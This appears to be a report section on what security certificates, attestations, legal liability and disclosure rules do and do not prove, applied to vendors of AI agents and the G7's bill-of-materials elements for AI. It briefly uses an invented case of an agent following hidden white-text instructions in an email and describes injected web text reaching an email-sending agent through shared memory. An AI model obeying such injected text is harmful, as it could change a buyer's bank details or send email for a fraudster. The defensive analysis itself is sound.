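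There were good reasons to doubt that assessors could have met the deadline. At the end of 2025, there were 92 authorised assessment firms with 633 certified assessors. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. To assess all of them every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. Rushed assessments could have repeated the problems alleged at Delve. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) had already made ten recommendations for improving how the Pentagon authorises assessment firms.

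The argument about cost is weaker. According to CSIS, the Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2, including roughly $31,000 for the assessment firm. The much larger figures that critics cite include the cost of meeting the requirements. Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reports Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. By those estimates, a firm that assesses itself still bears about two-thirds of the cost. If the suspension saves a contractor much more than the price of an assessment, that contractor may not have been meeting the requirements.

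Contractors generally welcomed the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said more than half of respondents to a request for comments supported it (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies also objected that an assessment describes a single moment, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security." This is a fair criticism of any certificate that lasts three years, but it applies equally to the self-assessments that remain.

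Nobody has yet shown that CMMC reduced breaches. In a request for comments reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, the Pentagon asked contractors whether self-assessment had changed how they manage security or whether they did it "only for compliance purposes". The suspension has also removed the best chance to measure the effect of outside assessments, because researchers could have compared contractors required to have one early with those whose contracts came up later.

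Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, mentions clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other standards and a narrower version of Phase II. The Pentagon had not approved any of these or set a new date.

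### What makes a signature costly

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. A contractor that wins work with a false security score and then sends an invoice may be making such a claim. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" covers lies, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not honest mistakes. A chief executive who deliberately avoids asking the engineers whether the score is accurate can therefore still be liable.

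The Act also allows private citizens to sue on the government's behalf. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the money, according to *Our Successes* by the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the law firm that represented MORSECORP's whistleblower. That person received $851,000, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. This matters because employees have information that buyers lack. For example, an engineer at the wholesaler's vendor would know whether the agent's servers kept each customer's data separate.

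Whether the Act deters lying depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the settlement. Suppose a contractor saves $388,600, the SBA's lower estimate, by reporting controls it does not have. If discovery would cost it $4.6 million, lying pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 8% (388,600 / 4,600,000). But settlements vary widely. Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, after the government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computer environment. With a settlement of that size, lying would pay if the chance of discovery were below about 44%. The calculation leaves out legal fees and lost contracts, which strengthen the deterrent.

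Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, warn that the suspension of CMMC's outside assessments could increase contractors' legal exposure under the False Claims Act. The Pentagon is again relying mainly on contractors' own statements, each of which could be the basis for a lawsuit. The withdrawn attestation form for civilian agencies carried a similar risk for its signers.

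### Illumina and the security of a product

A July 2025 settlement with Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, is closer to an agent vendor's position than the MORSECORP settlement because it concerned the security of a product rather than a contractor's internal systems. Illumina paid $9.8 million over machines it sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The Justice Department alleged that the machines' software had security vulnerabilities, that Illumina lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing them, and that it had falsely claimed the software met security standards, including NIST's.

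The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not a breach had occurred, and it did not allege that anyone had broken into the machines. A former Illumina director brought the case and received $1.9 million. Illumina settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the government's argument.

An agent vendor could face the same kind of lawsuit if it told a federal agency that its agent waited for human approval before every payment, while its engineers knew of a way to bypass the approval step. A vendor that promised only "industry-leading protection" would be much harder to sue.

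### What private buyers can do

The wholesaler cannot use the False Claims Act, which protects only government money. The wholesaler's main protection is a warranty, a promise in the contract that certain facts are true. If the vendor warrants that the agent cannot change bank details without approval, and the agent does change them without approval, the wholesaler can sue for its losses without proving that the vendor lied.

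Software contracts often limit this right. Many cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees, so a wholesaler that paid $24,000 for its agent and lost $150,000 to a fraudster might recover only $24,000. Many also state that the written contract is the entire agreement, which can make it harder for the buyer to rely on safeguards described on the vendor's website. A large buyer can negotiate better terms, and a later section covers the remedies in the US government's proposed contract language for AI. A small buyer can at least ask the vendor to copy its most important security claims into the contract, and a refusal may suggest that the vendor is not confident in them.

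The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims on customers' behalf, but customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend it to. In 2020, for example, the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video meetings, which would have prevented the company from accessing them, but held keys that could have given it access. Zoom agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments but paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot impose a fine for a first deceptive claim of this kind, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the settlement order.

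The FTC is now investigating AI developers under the same powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal records. It could then compare what they advertised with what their staff knew, which buyers can rarely do.

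### Whether liability makes vendors say less

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. SolarWinds had published a Security Statement on its website that described strong passwords and careful limits on access, and the SEC alleged that employees knew of serious failures in both. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including claims over general praise for the company's security in press releases and podcasts, but allowed the claim about the Security Statement to continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

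A cautious lawyer could conclude from the 2024 ruling that a company should delete its detailed security page and keep its slogans. Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems. A consultant gave MORSECORP an accurate score, which then became evidence against the company.

In the invented market of 100 vendors, 74 signed an attestation, and 38 of those (51%) had a working control. Suppose that half of the other 36 signers were lying and half were mistaken, and that the threat of lawsuits stops all the liars from signing. The share of signers with a working control then rises to 38 of 56, or 68%. If the threat also deters ten vendors whose controls work, the share falls to 28 of 46, or 61%. Attestations are still more reliable than they were without the threat, but buyers can no longer use them to identify those ten vendors.

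Defence contractors cannot avoid liability for false security claims by making none, because the Pentagon requires a security score before awarding the relevant contracts. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore more useful against them than against vendors of AI agents, who make most security claims voluntarily and can respond by making them vaguer. Large buyers could change this by refusing to consider vendors that do not answer specific questions about permissions, approval and isolation.

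## Measured effects of certificates, attestations and compulsory disclosure

Some certificates and disclosure rules have existed for 20 years or more, long enough for researchers to measure what followed. Buyers want to know from these measurements whether certified vendors are safer than others, while governments want to know whether the scheme made anyone safer. If only companies with good security apply for a certificate, and none of them changes anything to get it, the certificate helps buyers choose but doesn't improve anyone's security.

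This is an example of selection bias, which arises when the companies in a scheme already differ from those outside it. If careful companies are the ones that join, as with CISA's pledge, the scheme looks more effective than it is. Selection can also make a scheme look less effective than it is, for example if companies join to reassure their customers after a breach, or if those with something to hide are the most eager to get a certificate.

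### Website seals

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. Edelman compared the seal companies' membership lists with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, gave each sign-up form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

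| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

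These counts give real values for *s* and *f* in the formula for signed attestations, where *s* is the share of good vendors that sign and *f* is the share of bad vendors that do. A signature should increase trust in a vendor only if *s* is larger than *f*. The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites (*s*) and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (*f*). A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less, although about 95% of the sites displaying it were trustworthy.

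The mechanism is adverse selection, as in Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A dubious site probably gains more from a seal than a well-known shop does, and TRUSTe did little to keep dubious sites out. It relied mostly on applicants' own assessments of their practices and charged members up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue when it turned a site away. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

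Edelman suggests that visitors would be slow to learn to ignore such a seal. TRUSTe began with reputable members, and later applicants benefited from the reputation those members had given it. None of its 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating in the later SiteAdvisor data, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result because Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites had not changed.

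BBBOnLine was harder to join. A site had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and have a satisfactory record there. It also had to meet about three dozen privacy rules. BBBOnLine's members did better than average in the raw comparison, but that result rests on only three bad sites. If members had been no better than other sites, there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer bad ones. Edelman's regression for sites with forms or downloads even gives BBBOnLine a negative estimate, though this is not statistically significant either. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that a strict seal attracts trustworthy sites, though its evidence that a lax seal can attract untrustworthy ones is strong.

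Strict requirements also kept BBBOnLine's privacy seal programme small. It had issued only 631 seals, had a backlog of applicants, and closed to new applicants before Edelman's paper appeared. BBBOnLine's less demanding Reliability seal had some 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal holders.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither claim contradicts Edelman, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy and still send junk mail. The fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Later events supported the criticism of TRUSTe's checks.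 In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate, launched in 2014, covers an organisation's own computer systems. Anne W (2024), in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that government specialists had studied attacks on several large organisations. They concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack:

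- firewalls that allow only necessary connections from the internet
- secure configuration, such as removing services that a computer does not need
- access control, so that each user can reach only what their job requires
- protection against malware
- prompt installation of security updates

The Cyber Essentials certificate has two levels and lasts a year. For the basic level, an organisation completes an online assessment, which its board signs off, and an outside certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls, but an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. In the 12 months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held a certificate, including 9,905 with Plus, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK government.

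Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without one, according to the insurer whose free policy comes with the certificate. The cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, cited this figure in an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, as evidence that the government can "now prove" the scheme works.

The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the certificate reduces claims, because organisations choose to apply and those that do may already have been more careful. If the certificate had no effect and a single trait, such as carelessness about IT, explained the whole gap, careless organisations would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones (1/0.08), and carelessness would have to be at least 12.5 times as common among uncertified organisations. A single trait is unlikely to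 meet both conditions, so some protective effect is plausible, but several smaller differences could together produce much of the gap.

One such difference may be how organisations got their insurance. A certified organisation in the UK with turnover under £20 million can opt in to £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Uncertified organisations with the same policy presumably bought it, some perhaps because they expected trouble. An organisation that got its policy free may also be more likely to forget it has one, and so not claim after an attack. Anne W gives no number of policies or claims, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the 92% is. An earlier version of the figure, from claims in 2022, was 80%.

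The government's own evaluation did not measure breaches. Pye Tait Consulting, which carried it out, reasoned that successful attacks are infrequent and that organisations may not admit to them. The firm considered questioning organisations before they were certified and again at least a year later, but chose a quicker comparison, surveying 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate.

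Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. But uncertified organisations were similarly confident in their own security, which Pye Tait Consulting attributes partly to overconfidence. Certificate holders were more worried about falling victim to an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for uncertified organisations. Certification may have taught them about the risks, or worried organisations may be more likely to apply. Neither sample was fully representative, because certification bodies sent the survey to their own clients and only 6% of the uncertified organisations that interviewers telephoned took part.

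The evidence for the five controls is better than the evidence for the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. The certificate contributed to this protection only if it led organisations to adopt the controls, and most holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted them anyway. They may have overestimated that likelihood, since some interviewees said that applying had exposed weaknesses they had not known about.

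Clark also said organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the evaluation, published the same day, 8% of holders that used the scheme to manage supplier risk had noticed a fall in incidents, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell. The claim may rest on other data, but the evaluation gives it little support.

Newer evidence shows that selection can also make security controls look worse than they are. For the *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), Ipsos interviews the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities in successive years on behalf of the UK government. Organisations that had suffered a damaging incident by their first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five controls by the second. But 57% of them reported another damaging incident, through bad luck or continuing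 vulnerability, compared with 16% of those that had reported no incident at first. A researcher who looked only at the second interview would find recent victims among the most diligent organisations and might conclude that the controls had failed.

The insurer could produce a much better estimate by comparing each organisation's claims before and after certification, and by looking separately at those that applied because a customer insisted. In the evaluation, 35% of holders first got certified mainly because of a government contract, and these organisations did not self-select in the same way. Even a large effect would do little for the country as a whole at present, because fewer than 1% of eligible organisations hold a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

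The reason certified vendors make fewer claims matters less to the wholesaler choosing an agent. If the gap is real, a certified vendor is probably a safer choice even if certification did not itself improve the vendor's security. But the five controls protect the vendor's laptops and servers from common attacks, and none of them would stop an agent from following the instructions in the white-text email.

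### Hospitals that attested to their security

Kwon and Johnson's study of US hospitals deals with selection more directly. Under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, they had to demonstrate "meaningful use" of the records, not just install the software (Gantz, 2010, *Privacy and Security Considerations for EHR Incentives and "Meaningful Use"*).

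One requirement was a security attestation. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a help page from the software vendor SOAPware, reproduces the version for doctors. They had to answer "yes" to having conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they found. Hospitals had a similar requirement. Nobody normally checked the answer before paying, but federal auditors could examine it later and demand the money back.

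Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, asked whether hospitals that attested to the first stage of meaningful use had fewer data breaches afterwards. They first used propensity score matching, which estimates each hospital's likelihood of attesting from its known characteristics and pairs hospitals that attested with similarly likely ones that did not. They then compared the change in breaches between the two groups, the same calculation suggested for companies that signed CISA's pledge. The results depended on the type of breach.

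| Type of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement the following year |
| Internal and accidental, such as an employee losing records | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious, such as an employee stealing records | No link | No link |

This pattern is believable. A hospital that installs overdue updates should become harder to hack at once, but answering "yes" again the next year adds no further protection. A risk analysis does little to stop employees from stealing records they have permission to see. The early rise in accidental breaches is harder to interpret. Staff may have made more mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or hospitals that had just reviewed their security may have noticed mistakes they used to miss.

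Later work supports the first explanation. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* examined adopting electronic records and pursuing meaningful use separately from the attestation. Hospitals that introduced electronic records had 3.081 times the risk of a breach, mostly because of accidents. Pursuing meaningful use had no significant effect on breaches overall, but it multiplied the risk of accidental ones by 1.771. The government was therefore paying hospitals to adopt a technology that created new risks, and the security attestation may have offset only some of them.

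The main weakness of the 2018 study is that matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. If a hospital attested early because it had just hired a capable head of security, the estimated effect of attestation would include the effect of that person's work. The study also counts only breaches that hospitals detected and reported.

Attestation may help some organisations more than others. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security in hospitals whose security operations were already mature. If this holds for software, a large vendor with an experienced security team may gain little from another attestation.

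### Breach notification laws

A company cannot choose whether a law applies to it, which removes one form of selection. US states adopted breach notification laws at different times, beginning with California, and 45 had one by the end of 2009. The laws require organisations to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal information. Supporters expected that people who received a notice could watch their accounts or block new credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to send one.

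Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated the laws' effect from the different times at which states adopted them. Requiring companies to report breaches raises the number of reported breaches even if security improves, so they used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission instead. An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues describes 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. The method compares the change in complaints in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not yet done so, after removing lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

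The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average, according to the published estimate. If breaches cause 35% of identity thefts, the highest share the study mentions, the laws prevented about 2% of all identity thefts.

That estimate changed between drafts. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes the 2008 version as finding "no statistically significant effect". Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* described an early result, based on data to 2007, as a fall of just 2%. The later draft, with two more years of data, put the fall at 5.7%. More data should make an estimate more precise, so the change is no reason to dismiss the result, but it suggests that the figure is sensitive to the period studied.

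Complaints are also an imperfect measure of crime. Many victims never complain, and more than half of the victims in one survey did not know how the thief had obtained their details. If breach notices prompt victims to complain, the study would understate the benefit of these laws. States may also have adopted the laws alongside other measures against identity theft, which would lead the study to overstate the benefit.

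The argument that fear of losing customers makes companies improve their security assumes that customers leave after a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested that assumption at the US retailer Home Depot, which disclosed in September 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. The study used debit card sales through one large bank at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. It compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers could easily switch to Lowe's near the 188 stores, so sales there should have fallen relative to the other 114.

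The study found no evidence of a fall in sales or visits, and suggests that notification laws may therefore be ineffective. The sales result has a margin of error of about 18% in either direction, which is too imprecise to support much on its own. The result for visits is more informative, and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally.

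Other research has found that customers and investors punish companies for breaches, at least briefly. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Janakiraman and colleagues of a retailer that suffered a breach in only one of its sales channels. Affected customers spent less in that channel and moved to the other, but the effect faded with time. Romanosky and colleagues cite a short-lived fall of 0.6% in companies' share prices on the day they disclosed a privacy breach. Companies also have to pay for notices, call centres and lawsuits, so they still have some incentive to prevent breaches even if customers forgive them. Customers of an agent vendor may be slow to leave too, since a wholesaler that has built its order handling around one agent, like a Home Depot customer with no Lowe's nearby, has no easy alternative.

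Breach notification laws also vary by state. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari argues that earlier scholars ignored differences in who must receive a notice, who can enforce the law and how likely harm must be before a company has to disclose. Kesari uses identity theft reports since 2000 and synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before its law took effect. This suits the question better than a single national average, because strict laws could work even if weak ones do not. Every state now has a law, so researchers studying recent changes have no states without one to use for comparison.

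### Publishing flaws to speed up patches

When researchers find a flaw in a product, they can report it privately to the vendor or publish it. Publishing pressures the vendor to release a patch but also informs attackers. Many researchers compromise by telling the vendor first and setting a date on which they will publish whether or not a patch is ready.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how publishing a flaw affects how quickly the vendor patches it. They combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, with records from the security site SecurityFocus. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, if a vendor has a 1% daily chance of patching an unpublished flaw, customers wait 100 days on average.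 At two and a half times that rate, they would wait 40 days.

The comparison is between flaws that were public and flaws that were not yet public, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Someone may publish a flaw early because attackers are already using it, and the vendor would hurry to fix it anyway. The data also predate modern cloud services, which a vendor can patch without waiting for customers.

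Publishing flaws to get faster patches is worthwhile only if it does not help attackers more. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor released a patch for a previously secret flaw, attacks on that flaw jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can find the flaw by examining the patch, and customers remain exposed until they install it.

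The best-known deadline today is that of Project Zero, a Google security research team that gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws the team reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Vendors can therefore usually meet a 90-day deadline, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement it caused, because there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline and vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

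In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The aim is to help other companies that build on the product prepare for the patch. Buyers of AI agents would want the same kind of notice, since an agent's vendor may depend on a supplier's model or software that needs fixing.

Both publicity and learning about their weaknesses can lead firms to improve security. According to Romanosky and colleagues, Telang and Wattal found that software vendors' share prices fall when someone announces a flaw in their products, so vendors have a financial reason to care about flaws. Hydari and colleagues cite research by Zhuang and colleagues in which firms improved their security after simply learning of their own weaknesses, so some organisations apparently need the information more than the threat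 of publicity.

### Payment card rules and device labels

Any business that accepts payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies impose through contracts. Large merchants undergo a yearly assessment, while most small ones complete a questionnaire themselves. Banks can pass on fines to merchants that break the rules. No published study appears to isolate the standard's effect on breaches, although it dates from 2004 and combines self-attestation, outside assessment and penalties, which should make it a good case to study.

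Supporters often cite Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report*, which reported that none of the companies whose card breaches Verizon had investigated over ten years was fully compliant when breached. This is weaker evidence that compliance prevents breaches than it seems, because compliance was rare in general. Verizon found that about four in five companies failed an interim check between their yearly assessments. If 80% of all companies are non-compliant and compliance offers no protection, there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that ten breached companies will all be non-compliant. A much longer list of breaches would be harder to explain by chance, but investigators who know that a breach happened will still look harder for a failure than an assessor on a routine visit.

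The US retailer Target illustrates the difference between passing an assessment and staying compliant. Target said it was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers. Either the assessor missed something, Target's security slipped afterwards, or the standard did not cover what the attackers did. A buyer cannot tell from a certificate which of these is likely.

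Singapore has had a four-level security label for consumer devices, such as cameras and routers, since 2020. Manufacturers declare that their devices meet the requirements for the lower two levels, and laboratories test devices for the upper two. Researchers could use this to compare declared with tested security in a single market, but the published evidence is mostly about shoppers' preferences. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe, Manning and Wong (2020) offered about 3,000 people in the UK hypothetical choices between devices. People were more likely to choose a device with a security label and were willing to pay more for it.

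Vendors have a reason to provide security if they can charge for it, an incentive missing from Akerlof's market for lemons. But people often say they would pay for things they ignore in a shop, and a label can also win sales for a device that does not deserve it, as the TRUSTe seal did for websites. No published study appears to show that attackers compromise labelled devices less often than similar unlabelled ones.

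### The evidence compared

Each rating in the last column applies only to the outcome in its row, not to the scheme's overall worth. The table omits studies of software bills of materials, CISA's pledge and defence contractors' scores because none isolates an effect on security outcomes.

| Scheme | Who checks | Penalty | Measured outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful-use attestation | The hospital; federal auditors in some cases | Repayment of the incentive | Fewer external breaches at first; more accidental breaches, then fewer; no link with malicious internal ones | Moderate: matched comparison, but hospitals chose to attest |
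| TRUSTe seal | Mostly the website itself | Loss of the seal, very rarely | Untrustworthy sites more common among members (5.4% against 2.5%) | Strong on who gets a seal; does not measure whether the seal changes conduct |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The seal company and local bureaus | Loss of the seal | Untrustworthy sites less common among members (1.0% against 2.5%) | Weak: only three untrustworthy members |
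| Cyber Essentials | A certification body reviews answers; an assessor also runs tests for Plus | Loss of the certificate and of some government contracts | 92% fewer insurance claims | Weak on cause: voluntary applicants and no published counts |
| Breach notification laws | State authorities, and affected people in some states | Fines or lawsuits | About 6% less identity theft from breaches | Moderate: staggered laws, but self-reported crime and shifting estimates |
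| Publication of flaws | Outside researchers | Bad publicity and exposure to attack | Patch rate nearly two and a half times as high | Moderate on patch speed; less clear on attacks |
| Payment card standard | Outside assessors for large merchants; most small ones assess themselves | Fines through banks | No breached company in Verizon's cases fully compliant | Weak: no comparison with similar companies that escaped a breach |
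| Device security labels | The manufacturer or a laboratory, depending on the level | Loss of the label | Shoppers prefer labelled devices in experiments | Moderate on stated preferences; none on breaches |

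## Bills of materials for AI systems and agents

An ordinary program follows its code, so a list of its components covers much of what determines its behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on a language model, instructions in ordinary language, and the tools and accounts connected to it. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. Researchers have proposed more specialised bills of materials for agents.

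### What a component list leaves out

Suppose the vendor of the wholesaler's agent makes six changes in a year. It switches to a cheaper language model. It rewrites the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, and drops a sentence telling the agent to ignore requests it finds in emails. It connects a tool that issues refunds, extends the agent's access from contact details to bank details, lets it remember past conversations, and starts sending attachments to another company's translation service. Any of these changes could make the white-text email more dangerous. But the vendor could make all six without adding or updating any software libraries, so the agent's SBOM would stay the same.

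The connections between parts matter too. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for analysing agents' source code, gives an example with two agents. One can search the web but not send email, and the other can send email if a person approves. The first can hand its work to the second, and they share a memory. Text on a web page could therefore influence an email from an agent that never visited the page. A list of both agents and both tools would not reveal this route.

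### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. Agencies including CISA and Germany's BSI wrote it, working with the European Commission. In the document, an SBOM for AI adds information about models, datasets and AI-specific properties to the general SBOM fields. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the document in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such an SBOM, and expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

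The guidance is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with EU AI Act obligations that will be binding once in effect, and suggests that the guidance could help companies meet some of them.

The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

- Metadata (10 elements) describes the SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature.
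- System-level properties (9) cover the system's components, the flow of data between them and to outside services, and what happens to users' data.
- Models (13) cover each model's name, version, producer, hash, training methods and known limitations.
- Datasets (10) cover where the data came from and whether it is sensitive.
- Infrastructure (2) covers the software and hardware needed to run the system.
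- Security properties (4) cover security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators (2) cover measurements of security and of operation.

This is much more informative than an ordinary SBOM. The data flow element would show the wholesaler that its customers' emails go to an outside model supplier. The data usage element could link to a document explaining whether anyone uses those emails to improve a model.

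The model's hash is likely to be the weakest entry in the bill of materials. An author without access to the model file should mark the hash as unknown. A vendor that reaches its model over the internet has no copy of the file, so "unknown" would be the correct entry for many agents.

No element specifically covers what an agent may do or when it must wait for approval, though a vendor could describe both under security controls. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, and recognised that this could help buyers judge how much damage a compromised system might do. It left the element out because jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Those differences are a good reason not to prescribe how autonomous a system may be, but a weaker reason not to ask how autonomous it is, since a vendor can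 state whether its agent issues refunds unsupervised whatever the local rules are.

### Security controls and metrics

In the security controls element, the SBOM's author describes the controls in place. The working group's examples include general measures, such as encryption and access controls, and AI-specific ones, such as input filters and "prompt injection controls and tools" for agents. The author can link to a guideline it followed but does not have to report any test, so an accurate entry can list a prompt injection filter without indicating how many attacks it stops.

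The other three security elements are easier to check. One lists the producer's certifications, which a buyer can confirm with the issuers. Another links to the producer's security.txt file, which tells researchers how to report flaws, and the third links to a database showing whether attackers can exploit known flaws in the system.

The metrics cluster comes closest to providing evidence that a control works. Its security element covers benchmark results, such as how well a system resists manipulation, and its operational element covers measures such as uptime and how long incidents take to resolve. But the group names no benchmark, sets no pass mark and does not ask for an outside tester. A vendor can therefore report whichever test makes its agent look best, and a buyer may be unable to compare two vendors' results.

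The group acknowledges that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This works well for an agent's libraries, but less well when the danger comes from a combination of permissions, such as permission to read emails from strangers and to change bank details.

### The G7 list applied to the wholesaler's agent

The entries in this table are invented. An assessor here is someone whom the vendor lets inspect its code, settings and records.

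| Element | Entry for the wholesaler's agent | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author signature | Signed by the vendor | Checkable by the buyer |
| System components | Email reader, customer-record tool, hosted language model | Checkable by an assessor |
| System data flow | Emails pass from the vendor's server to the model supplier | Checkable by an assessor |
| System data usage | The model supplier does not keep emails or train on them | Taken on trust |
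| Model name and version | The name the supplier gives its current model | Taken on trust: an assessor can see which model the vendor requests, but not which one the supplier runs |
| Model hash | Unknown | Taken on trust: there is no value to check |
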